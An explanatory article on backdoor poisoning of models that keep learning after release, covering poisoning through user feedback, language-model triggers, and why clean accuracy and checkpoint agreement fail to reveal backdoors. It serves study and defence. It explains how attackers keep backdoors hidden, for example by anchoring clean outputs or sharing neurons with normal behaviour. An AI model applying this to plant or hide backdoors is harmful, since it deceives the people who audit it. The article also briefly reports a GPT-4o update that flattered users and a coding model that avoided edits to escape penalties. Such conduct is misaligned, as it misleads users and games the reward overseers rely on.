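# Backdoor poisoning of models that keep learning online, and why it is hard to detect

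## Backdoors, and models that are updated in use

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. It makes the model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and otherwise has no effect. An attacker can plant one by altering part of the model's training data, which is a form of data poisoning. Many models now keep training after release on data from users and other outsiders, so each update is another opportunity to plant a backdoor, though it may also remove an existing one.

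Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to sort sellers' photographs into "permitted" and "prohibited". Every week its engineers train the classifier further on 10,000 new photographs, taking some of the labels from the sellers' descriptions. One seller uploads 100 photographs of banned knives, each with the same small yellow sticker in view, and describes them as kitchen tools. After that week's training, the classifier accepts almost any banned item that has the sticker beside it, but still rejects knives without the sticker as reliably as before.

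The trigger here is the sticker, but it could be a word in a language model or a small subgraph in a model that works on networks of linked records. The poisoning rate is the share of an update's training data that the attacker has altered, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If the engineers add the sticker to 200 photographs of banned goods and the classifier passes 190 of them, the rate is 95%. This rate needs to be compared with that of a classifier with no backdoor, which also lets some banned goods through.

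Much poisoning aims simply to make the model worse. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, used a series of altered batches to prime an image classifier so that one further update cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, found that an attacker with access to only the current task's data, and not the model, can use standard image corruptions to lower performance on old tasks and hinder the learning of new ones. Teams can detect this kind of damage after the fact by measuring accuracy on clean data. A successful backdoor is harder to detect because it leaves that accuracy, which is what most teams monitor, roughly unchanged.

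The US standards institute NIST (2025) puts the two under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks, as breakdowns of availability and violations of integrity. It also notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because someone has to plant the rule and later present the trigger. The second condition is easy to meet on a marketplace where anyone can upload a photograph, but much harder where the model receives inputs only from trusted staff.

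A poisoning rate also needs to be stated with the period it covers. In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, the model trained on clean data for forty passes, and the attacker then altered every example for two more passes. The poisoning rate was 100% over those two passes and about 4.8% over all of training.

### Ways of updating a model

In online learning, training goes on as data arrive, one example or small batch at a time. Write θₜ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after t steps, and Sₜ for the batch that arrives next. The basic step is then

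θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β ∇L(Sₜ; θₜ)

where L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest, and β is a small step size. Earlier data play no part in the step except through the mark they have already left on θₜ.

Periodic fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic at longer intervals. Engineers gather data for a week or a month, train the current model on it, test the result and release it. The marketplace updates its model this way. Each release is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights.

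*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all their data, old and new, despite the expense. This removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights. It does not help if the 100 knife photographs are still in the archive, because the new network is trained on them too.

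Continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks with methods meant to keep earlier skills. The term overlaps with online learning, since a continual learner may also see each example only once. Researchers usually make the sequence by splitting a standard dataset. For example, Split MNIST divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Real data streams seldom have such clear boundaries between tasks, and van de Ven and colleagues warn that some methods rely on them, for example to decide when to store a copy of the model. A result about how long a backdoor lasts on a five-task benchmark may therefore not hold for a classifier whose input photographs change slightly every week.

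### Forgetting, and the methods against it

A network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, quickly and drastically, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training moves the weights to reduce the error on the new task, and nothing keeps them near the values that worked for the old one. Experiments in 1989 showed that these many small changes disrupt earlier tasks, though some researchers in the 1980s had hoped their effects would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together during training, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

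The problem still occurs in practice. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters fine-tuned commercial language models on its own work. The models improved at the target tasks, but other capabilities deteriorated.

*PromptFusion* (2023), a paper on continual learning, sorts the remedies into three families. One penalises changes to important weights. After each task the method estimates how much each weight mattered, and adds a term to the loss:

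L_total(θ) = L_current(θ) + ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the previous task and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ, so weights with an Fᵢ near zero can change freely to fit the new task. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this type, takes Fᵢ from the Fisher information, which under certain assumptions indicates how a small change to the weight would affect the loss. Learning without Forgetting, a closely related method, penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights.

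Replay mixes some stored old examples into each update, so that the loss covers both old and new data. A fairly small number of old examples can be enough, because keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Some systems train a second model to generate substitutes for the old examples, though good generators are hard to train on complex data.

The remaining family of methods gives each task its own parameters. These may be a separate output layer, a separate set of active neurons or, at the extreme, a separate network, which eliminates forgetting. The model grows as tasks are added, and the task must be known before the system can select the right parameters.

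Task-incremental and class-incremental learning differ in whether the model is told at test time which task an input belongs to. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this with a network that first learns to tell pianos from guitars, and later saxophones from violins. In the task-incremental setting, the network is told which pair a picture comes from and only has to choose within that pair. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all four instruments, so it may have to tell a piano from a violin even though the two never appeared together in training. The marketplace fits neither setting well, because its two labels stay the same while the photographs change. The literature calls this domain-incremental learning.

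The meaning of an attack success rate depends on the number of classes. If a network chooses between two classes, random guessing picks the attacker's class half the time, so a 50% success rate may mean that the backdoor is gone. With ten classes, the same rate would be strong evidence that the backdoor is still there.

A network learns a backdoor during training, so it can also gradually forget it, and a method designed to reduce forgetting may preserve the backdoor.

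### What the attacker controls

The weakest attackers can only add material to the stream, but they differ in how much of that material they control. The marketplace seller controls both the photograph and its label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies inputs but somebody else labels them. Where a company trains its model on ratings, the attacker may write no training answers and only approve or disapprove of what the model produces.

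An attacker with access to the training code is in a stronger position. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, study an attacker who changes how the software computes the loss but has no access to the training data. In their other scenario, the attacker controls the training of one task in the sequence, and honest parties train the rest. The strongest attacker supplies a whole checkpoint that the victim then builds on. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report on coding agents, treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as supply-chain threats that can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Guo and colleagues cite more than 600 million downloads of ready-made models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2023 alone.

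This ranking is rough. Altered code may run again at every update until someone replaces it, whereas an attacker who had only one task to work with depends on the effect lasting through later updates. But how far a finding applies depends on the attacker's level of access. If a backdoor survives many updates after an attacker has run the whole training of a task, that doesn't show that a seller with 100 photographs could plant one as durable. Similarly, even a good filter on incoming photographs can't remove a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

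### Models that learn from their users

Where a company trains a model on its customers' behaviour, ordinary customers have the lowest level of access. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model this way several times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and penalties and adjusts the model's weights towards higher reward, a procedure known as reinforcement learning. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

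By March 2026 Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, a coding model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that releases can be as little as five hours apart. Each new checkpoint first goes through test suites that look for significant regressions. Monitoring also caught a fault introduced by training. Composer had begun to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The fault showed up as a fall in the overall rate of editing. A backdoor that acts only on a rare trigger would barely change that rate, and the test suites would miss it unless one of their tasks happened to contain the trigger.

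OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT less often, but in April 2025 a faulty update still passed its review. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. Three days after the rollout finished, the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, along with other changes. No attacker was involved, and the fault was visible in ordinary conversation.

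An attacker could deliberately use the same rating buttons to poison a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could write prompts and rate the replies, but not write the replies. The user prompted the model to make false statements and gave them high ratings. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, a language model with seven billion parameters chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

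In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so a large volume of honest feedback did not drown out such a user. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, against 34% with no poison. Ten thousand examples is far below Cursor's volumes, though, and multiple-choice questions make the attack look more effective than open ones do. When asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model mostly answered from its earlier training. Even in a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers were false. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers at the original 10% poisoning rate. The main experiments used a training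 method that takes single replies marked good or bad. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, the effect was 11% in multiple choice, relative to the model before tuning, and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, but it looks much weaker.

Strictly speaking, this is poisoning without a backdoor, since the false claim comes up for anyone who asks the question. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adds a trigger. 10% of the preference pairs were used to train two language models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The models' scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. Both learned to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies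 to new prompts. The attacker supplied the training pairs, which a user who can only rate replies cannot do.

Anyone checking such a model for backdoors must start with a particular checkpoint. During a one-day inspection, Composer may go through four releases, and Tab a dozen or more. A clean result can become outdated with the next poisoned batch, and so can a positive one, because later training may erase the backdoor unintentionally. The auditor therefore has to work out what they can conclude about the current checkpoint and how many updates that conclusion will hold for.

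## How a poisoned update adds a trigger rule beside normal behaviour

A training run handles a poisoned example exactly as it handles an honest one. It lowers the average loss over everything in the update, and the attacker's examples count towards that average in proportion to their number. If α is the poisoning rate, the loss splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − α) × L_clean(θ) + α × L_backdoor(θ)

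L_clean is the average loss on the honest examples, and L_backdoor is the average loss on the triggered ones, measured against the attacker's chosen label. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a study of malware classifiers, gives the same two terms equal weight in the attacker's objective, which suits an attacker who runs the whole training. The marketplace seller is limited to a weight of α.

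Even so, a small α can account for most of the loss. Suppose the seller uploads 200 of the week's 10,000 photographs, so that α is 2%. On a typical honest photograph, the classifier already gives the right label a probability of about 95%, which is a loss of 0.05 on the usual measure (the negative logarithm of that probability). It is also confident that knives are prohibited, and gives the attacker's label, "permitted", a probability of only 0.1%, so the loss on the poisoned photographs is about 6.9. The honest photographs contribute 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 to the total and the poisoned ones contribute 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.138, or about 74% of the total of 0.187. At the 1% rate of the original example, the poisoned photographs would still make up 58%.

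The poisoned photographs make up such a large share of the total loss only because the classifier is already good. An untrained classifier that gives each label 50% has the same loss, 0.69, on every photograph, so the poisoned photographs account for just 2% of the total. A model that keeps training after release is already good at the start of every update, so poisoned examples make up a large share of its loss too.

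### Why the clean behaviour barely moves

The 74% is only a rough guide, because training follows the gradient, not the loss. With this loss and two labels, the strength of an example's push on the model's output equals the probability the model still gives to the label the example doesn't have. That probability is 0.999 for a poisoned photograph and about 0.05 for an honest one. Weighted by their numbers, the poisoned photographs push with a strength of 0.02 and the honest ones with 0.048. If the honest photographs all pushed in the same direction, their push would be more than twice as strong as that of the poisoned ones.

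In a trained model, the gradients from clean photographs nearly cancel. A photograph of a bread knife pushes a certain weight up slightly, a photograph of a cake slice pushes it down, and the average is close to zero. If it weren't, earlier training could have lowered the clean loss further by moving that weight. But the poisoned photographs all push the model towards "permitted" when the sticker is in view, so their gradients add up.

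Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, give an approximate formula for the resulting change in the weights:

δ ≈ −η H⁻¹ g*

Here η is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and g* is the gradient on the poisoned examples at the clean model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at those weights, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step longer in directions where the clean loss curves gently and shorter where it curves sharply. Under this approximation, the backdoor loss falls in proportion to η, while the clean loss rises in proportion to η². The formula assumes a small step, so it describes the start of the process better than the end.

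Experiments by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues show that a backdoor can be added to a clean model with little change to its weights. The researchers used BadNets, an early and simple attack that pastes a fixed patch onto some training images and changes their labels. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the attack started from a clean model and had the full dataset, its success rate reached 99.35%, and the weights ended at a distance of 2.1 from the clean ones. When the same attack started from random weights, the distance was 44.1.

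In online learning, the honest gradients cancel less completely. At a 2% poisoning rate, a batch of 50 photographs contains one poisoned photograph on average, and the other 49 are too few for their gradients to cancel fully. If sellers have also started photographing their goods differently, the honest gradients share a direction, and the model needs to move that way. A poisoned update then also changes the model's behaviour on clean photographs, as an honest update would.

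### How fast the model learns the trigger

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets examples mixed in from the start. After ten passes through the data, the attack success rate was 100%, while clean accuracy was 71% and had reached 94% by the hundredth pass. The network probably learned the backdoor faster because the patch looks the same in every poisoned image, while photographs of cats vary. The poisoned examples' share of the loss can't explain the difference in speed, because the network began untrained.

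In a label-specific attack, the wrong answer depends on the object as well as the trigger. Wang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Training with More Confidence* that the model must then recognise the original class before it can convert it into the attacker's label, so it learns this kind of backdoor more slowly than one that depends only on the trigger.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, followed the process by giving the poisoned examples an adjustable weight b:

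L_total(θ) = L_clean(θ) + b × L_backdoor(θ) + λ Ω(θ)

The clean term keeps its full weight. The last term is regularisation, a penalty Ω on large model weights with strength λ. As b goes from 0 to 1, the poisoned data go from having no effect on training to counting like any other data. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against b. In models flexible enough to fit the trigger, this curve fell steeply while the loss on clean test inputs stayed almost constant, even with a high poisoning rate. More poison, a larger or more visible trigger and weaker regularisation all made the curve steeper.

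Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two image networks on a ten-class dataset. With 5% poisoned data and ten passes, the attack succeeded on 42% of triggered images in the smaller network and 72% in the larger one. With 15% poisoned data and fifty passes, the figures were 89% and 95%. Clean accuracy was between 95.7% and 98.9% in every run, so no one could tell from it whether the attack worked on about half of triggered images or nearly all of them.

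They propose measuring how easily a model learns a backdoor by the slope of the curve at b = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This measure works well for simple classifiers but is less useful for the neural networks. At the smallest step they tried, all eight networks scored above 0.995, although their attack success rates ranged from 42% to 95%.

In experiments with simple two-class models, some settings, usually with strong regularisation, gave high clean accuracy while the model still failed to learn the trigger. A model has to become more complex to fit the trigger, and the regularisation penalty prevents this. The range of safe settings shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible. A team updating a large network could therefore regularise each update as much as accuracy allows, but it couldn't rely on this to keep the trigger out.

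### A toy network with the rule in two places

The loss leaves open where in the network the backdoor ends up. A very small network shows why this matters. It takes three numbers from a photograph: k for knife-like features and c for features of kitchen tools, both between 0 and 1, and s for the sticker, which is 1 if the sticker is in view and 0 otherwise. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Before the attack, the network has two neurons:

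K = ReLU(k), C = ReLU(c), output y = C − K

A positive y means "permitted". A spatula with k = 0.1 and c = 0.8 gets y = 0.7, so the network permits it. A knife with k = 0.9 and c = 0.2 gets y = −0.7, so the network rejects it.

In the first backdoored version, the network gains a third neuron, D = ReLU(2s), and the output becomes y = C − K + D. D is a dedicated neuron, meaning that it serves only the backdoor and outputs zero on clean inputs. In the second version, the sticker feeds into the existing neuron for kitchen tools, so C = ReLU(c + 2s) and the output is still y = C − K. C is then a shared neuron, used for both normal behaviour and the backdoor.

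| Photograph | K, both versions | C, dedicated version | D, dedicated version | C, shared version | Output y, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatula | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Knife | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Knife with sticker | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

On every clean photograph, both versions give the same output as the original network. Their outputs also match each other on every triggered photograph, because c is never negative. So someone who can only submit photographs and see the outputs can't tell the two versions apart, even if they have the sticker.

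The two versions differ internally. In the dedicated version, neuron D stays at zero on every clean photograph, which might make an inspector suspicious. Deleting D removes the backdoor and changes nothing else. The shared version has no silent neuron to find. Neuron C behaves normally until someone shows the network the sticker, which raises it to 2.2, above its usual maximum of 1. Deleting C also stops the backdoor, but it lowers the spatula's output to −0.1, so the network rejects spatulas. The exact repair is to cut only the connection from s to C, but the inspector would need to know what s is.

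Training in this toy model favours the shared version at first. C already connects to the output, so adding a small amount to the weight between s and C raises the output on a poisoned photograph by the same amount. A route through D needs one connection into D and another out of it. If both start at 0.1, changing either has only a tenth of the effect. Training on clean photographs doesn't counteract any of these changes, because s is 0 on them, which makes the gradient for the connections from s 0 as well. A real network has many neurons with different starting weights, and some of those neurons may already respond to small yellow squares, so training can follow both routes at once.

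Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give an exact solution for a single neuron that can develop a detector of its own:

f(x) = w·x + ½ q (u·x)² + c₀

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to the input's component along a direction u, and q sets its strength. The neuron trains on two overlapping clouds of points, with a few points from one cloud shifted by the trigger and relabelled. q is exactly zero without poison, but poisoning increases it to the extent that u lines up with the trigger, which makes the squared term a trigger detector. Clean accuracy changes only with the square of the poisoning rate, so a small initial dose of poison barely affects it.

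The detector makes the attack much easier. In a purely linear model, an attacker who cuts the poisoning rate to a hundredth of its original value needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate. With the detector, a trigger about three times as strong is enough. The solution fixes u at the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let ordinary gradient descent choose u, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best alignment. Networks trained on three standard image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn new features than when their features were frozen. This suggests that calculations based on linear models overstate how hard an attack is.

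### Equal accuracy, different answers

In the toy network, s is exactly zero on clean photographs, but in a real network a yellow price tag may look a little like the sticker and change some of the answers on clean photographs. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues therefore distinguish global consistency with the earlier model, which means the same overall accuracy, from instance-wise consistency, which means the same answer on each input.

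Two checkpoints can be equally accurate and still give different predictions. Suppose two checkpoints of the marketplace classifier each label 95% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. They agree on every photograph if they make the same 500 mistakes, but disagree on 1,000 if their mistakes never overlap.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues use five measures of agreement between two models. Two average the squared differences between the models' outputs, one using probabilities and the other using logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Two more, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, compare the models' probability distributions on each input. The fifth is the correlation, across test inputs, between whether one model is correct and whether the other is.

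In the BadNets run that started from a clean model and used all the data, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.72% to 94.79%, but the correlation between the two models' correctness on individual images was only 0.739. On a test set of 10,000 images, one model would be right and the other wrong on roughly 260, yet a team that compares only accuracy would see a gain of just seven correct images.

An attacker can reduce this disagreement with the anchoring method of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the attacker's loss for the squared change in each logit on clean data. With this penalty, the correlation rose to 0.822 and the average logit distance fell from 0.998 to 0.371, while the attack still succeeded 99.32% of the time. In the toy network, the agreement on clean inputs was perfect. High agreement with the last checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that an update was clean.

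Low agreement between the updated model and the earlier checkpoint is also hard to interpret, because a clean update changes answers too. A team can record the usual range of agreement for its routine updates and investigate any update that falls well outside it. This requires a fixed set of trusted inputs and the earlier checkpoint, but no knowledge of the trigger.

Whether a backdoor's side effects show up also depends on which inputs are tested. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and trained matching clean ones. The backdoors hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks, but some of the poisoned models deviated sharply on tests of truthfulness. The models also became broadly easier to jailbreak, meaning that other prompts could get them past their safety training. These side effects appeared without the trigger, and a test of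 general ability would miss them.

### Finding the neurons a backdoor depends on

To find out which neurons matter to a backdoor, a researcher who knows the trigger can remove them one at a time. Nguyen and colleagues define the backdoor sensitivity of a neuron as

ζ = L_bd(f) − L_bd(f without the neuron)

L_bd is the loss on triggered inputs against their true labels, so it is high as long as the backdoor works. A large positive ζ means that removing the neuron restores the correct predictions.

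Researchers need to measure each neuron's effect on both the backdoor and normal behaviour, because sensitivity to the trigger doesn't show whether a neuron serves only the backdoor. In the dedicated toy network, D serves only the backdoor and has a sensitivity of 1.14 on the knife with the sticker. In the shared network, C, the neuron for kitchen tools, has a slightly higher sensitivity of 1.20. The loss on clean photographs distinguishes them. Removing D leaves the loss on the spatula at 0.40, while removing C raises it to 0.74.

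Sensitivity is also measured one neuron at a time, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores neurons' joint effects. If the toy network had two copies of D, the knife would still pass if we removed only one of them.

They applied the measure to a four-layer network that classifies Windows programs as harmless or malicious, and selected the most sensitive 20% of neurons in each layer. In a clean model, adding the trigger to malware hardly changed these neurons' activations. In the backdoored model, the activations shifted, and the shift grew from layer to layer until the network classified the malware as harmless. This looks more like a disturbance building up through the network than a single switch. The researchers chose the 20% themselves, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of the neurons belong to the backdoor. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also chose their own cutoff,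 counting the 3% of neurons with the largest contributions on poisoned inputs as compromised.

Wang and colleagues approach the question through geometry. A patch trigger sets certain pixels to fixed values and leaves the rest alone:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here m marks the pixels that the trigger covers, t holds their new values and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If an input had only three values and the trigger fixed the third, every triggered input would lie on one plane. According to the paper's theorem, a backdoor corresponds to exactly one such flat region, or hyperplane, if it always works and no other trigger activates it. The model gives the attacker's label to every input in that region.

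The theorem follows fairly directly from what a patch is, and real attacks meet its conditions only approximately. It describes the space of inputs and doesn't identify which neurons carry the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that in a backdoored ResNet-18, the trigger pushed the inputs of the affected neurons above zero, where ReLU returns its input unchanged. The neurons then act as a linear function, which can produce a flat region. But the backdoor in this test came from a training method that confines it to certain neurons, so the test provides little evidence about where an ordinary poisoned update would put one.

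Flat regions of this kind don't prove there was an attacker, either. Earlier researchers found natural backdoors, which are strong trigger-like patterns in networks trained only on clean data, and Wang and colleagues designed their defence to deal with both natural and planted backdoors.

How much a backdoor shares with normal behaviour depends largely on the rule it carries out. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients on a batch of clean inputs and a batch of triggered ones. At 90 degrees, a small training step on one batch has no effect on the loss of the other. The angle was 78.8 degrees for the BadNets patch attack and 43.0 degrees for a composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary features. Making the patch attack label-specific reduced its angle to between 47 and 50 degrees. The composite and label-specific attacks both need the model's normal ability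 to recognise objects, so we would expect some overlap. The poisoning rate made little difference. With a universal patch, the angle was 77.9 degrees at 1% poison and 80.2 degrees at 50%.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat gradients about 70 degrees apart in a deep network as orthogonal, but gradients at that angle have a cosine similarity of 0.34, where 0 would mean no overlap. Gradients can also form a wide angle even when they involve the same neuron. In the shared toy network, only poisoned photographs produce a gradient for the connection from s to C, although C works on both poisoned and clean photographs.

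Clean-label attacks may also cause the backdoor and normal behaviour to share neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies these attacks in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Deleting neurons that were quiet on clean inputs didn't reliably remove the backdoor, which the paper attributes to the model learning the trigger with neurons that also process clean samples. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since deletion also fails if it removes the wrong neurons. A defence described in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) assumes this overlap and looks for components that are highly relevant to both normal behaviour and the backdoor.

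### Backdoors spread through language models

The most detailed evidence of sharing comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. They replaced the activation of one head at a time and measured how far this moved the model towards the new language. They ranked the heads by this effect, once for the trigger and once for ordinary text in that language. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, between three and six of the top ten heads appeared on both lists, an overlap that would almost never occur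 by chance.

The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Removing the overlapping heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that it is close to a default.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads gather the phrase into the last word position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, language probes (simple classifiers trained to tell French activations from English ones) mostly classify the signal as English. The last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63%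 of the effect. It processes this signal the same way it processes natural French. Disrupting the last word position at any layer stops the trigger completely, but also damages the model's other abilities.

Most of the backdoor's output stage consists of components the model also uses for ordinary French, but its signal in the middle layers doesn't look like French at all.

A part that reacts to the trigger may also contribute little to the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon. These small networks rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text, then switched those features off or added them to clean prompts.

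In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for the French and German triggers detected them equally well, each scoring 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed triggers and false alarms, but the French features had much more effect on the output. With a French feature added, up to 95% of clean prompts continued in French, and removing the selected features cut triggered switching by 38 percentage points. For German, the figures were 7% and 2 points. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers also detected the trigger reliably, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch. An auditor who finds a neuron or feature that fires only on the trigger has good evidence that the model recognises the trigger, but may not have found anything that controls the behaviour.

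In all three Gaperon studies, the researchers knew the trigger from the start. The backdoors also came from pre-training, and their output was fluent French or German, which the model had to learn anyway. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the model in the same way.

Different backdoors may also share features. Antoun and colleagues found that some features responded to both Latin phrases in the 8-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) builds a detection method on this idea by collecting features that recur in at least two of three known backdoors and testing them on backdoors that weren't used to select them.

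*SafeSeek* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence for dedicated parts in another model. It examines a backdoor that makes Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, refuse requests when the trigger is present. Removing a very small set of connections restored the model's answers, raising their overlap with the expected text from 2.9% to 52.7%, and the model kept its general abilities. The result shows that this backdoor depended on some connections that the model otherwise hardly needed. It does not show that the whole backdoor is small, because one cut can stop a process that runs through many components, as disrupting a single word position did in Gaperon.

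Neurons are therefore better understood as lying on a scale from "clean" to "poisoned" than as being one or the other. A neuron's place depends on how much removing it would weaken the backdoor and how much it would harm normal behaviour. D and K in the toy network are at opposite ends, and the shared version of C is in between. A fixed patch that works on any image tends to produce neurons more like D, while a trigger made of ordinary features tends to produce neurons more like C. An attacker with enough control over training may deliberately try to place the backdoor in neurons that the model's tasks also depend on.

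## Estimating how long a backdoor survives ordinary updates

Suppose the marketplace seller poisons one weekly update and then stops. The unaware engineers keep training the classifier on honest photographs, and each update may weaken the backdoor. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) measures a backdoor's survivability, which is the largest number of updates after the poisoning stops during which the attack success rate stays above a chosen level. The paper sets that level at 50%.

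If the success rate is 95% after the poisoned update and then 88%, 71%, 54% and 38% after the next four, the survivability is three. With a level of 80%, it would be one. A survivability of zero means only that the rate fell below the level at the first clean update, so the backdoor may still work on, for example, four out of ten triggered photographs.

### A guarantee for simple models

Li and colleagues first prove that clean training removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point. Clean training converges to the lowest point of the clean loss wherever it starts, so starting from a backdoored model only adds steps.

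Let θ* be the weights at that lowest point, and θ_mix the weights that minimise the mixture of clean and backdoor loss at poisoning rate α. The distance between them is limited:

‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α ‖∇L_backdoor(θ*)‖ / (α s_b + (1 − α) s_c)

Here s_b and s_c are the smallest curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training then brings the weights within a distance ε of θ* after about

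T = α G / (ε (α s_b + (1 − α) s_c))

steps, where G limits how sharply the backdoor loss can curve. If both smallest curvatures equal s, this simplifies to αG/(εs). A backdoor planted with 10% poison then takes ten times as many steps to remove as one planted with 1%, and getting twice as close to θ* takes twice as many steps. The result also requires a learning rate (the step size β in the update rule) that starts large and shrinks as training goes on.

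The theorem assumes that the clean data come from the same distribution as the original data, so it doesn't cover drift. Neural networks also break its main assumption. In the dedicated version of the toy network, neuron D is silent on every clean photograph, so changing its incoming weight from 2 to 0 doesn't change the clean loss. The bowl is flat in that direction, so the clean loss has no gradient to move the weight.

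### Fifteen updates with drifting images

Li and colleagues tested ResNet-9, a small image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the initial model on half of each training set and used the other half for 15 updates. To imitate gradual drift, they rotated the MNIST digits by a further 4 degrees at each update and slightly shifted the hue of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without updates, accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

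The researchers tested BadNets and two less visible attacks: Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The attacker altered 10% of the data once, either in the initial training set or in the first update. The researchers repeated each experiment with five models and measured survivability over 14 updates, so a score of 14 means the backdoor lasted at least 14 updates.

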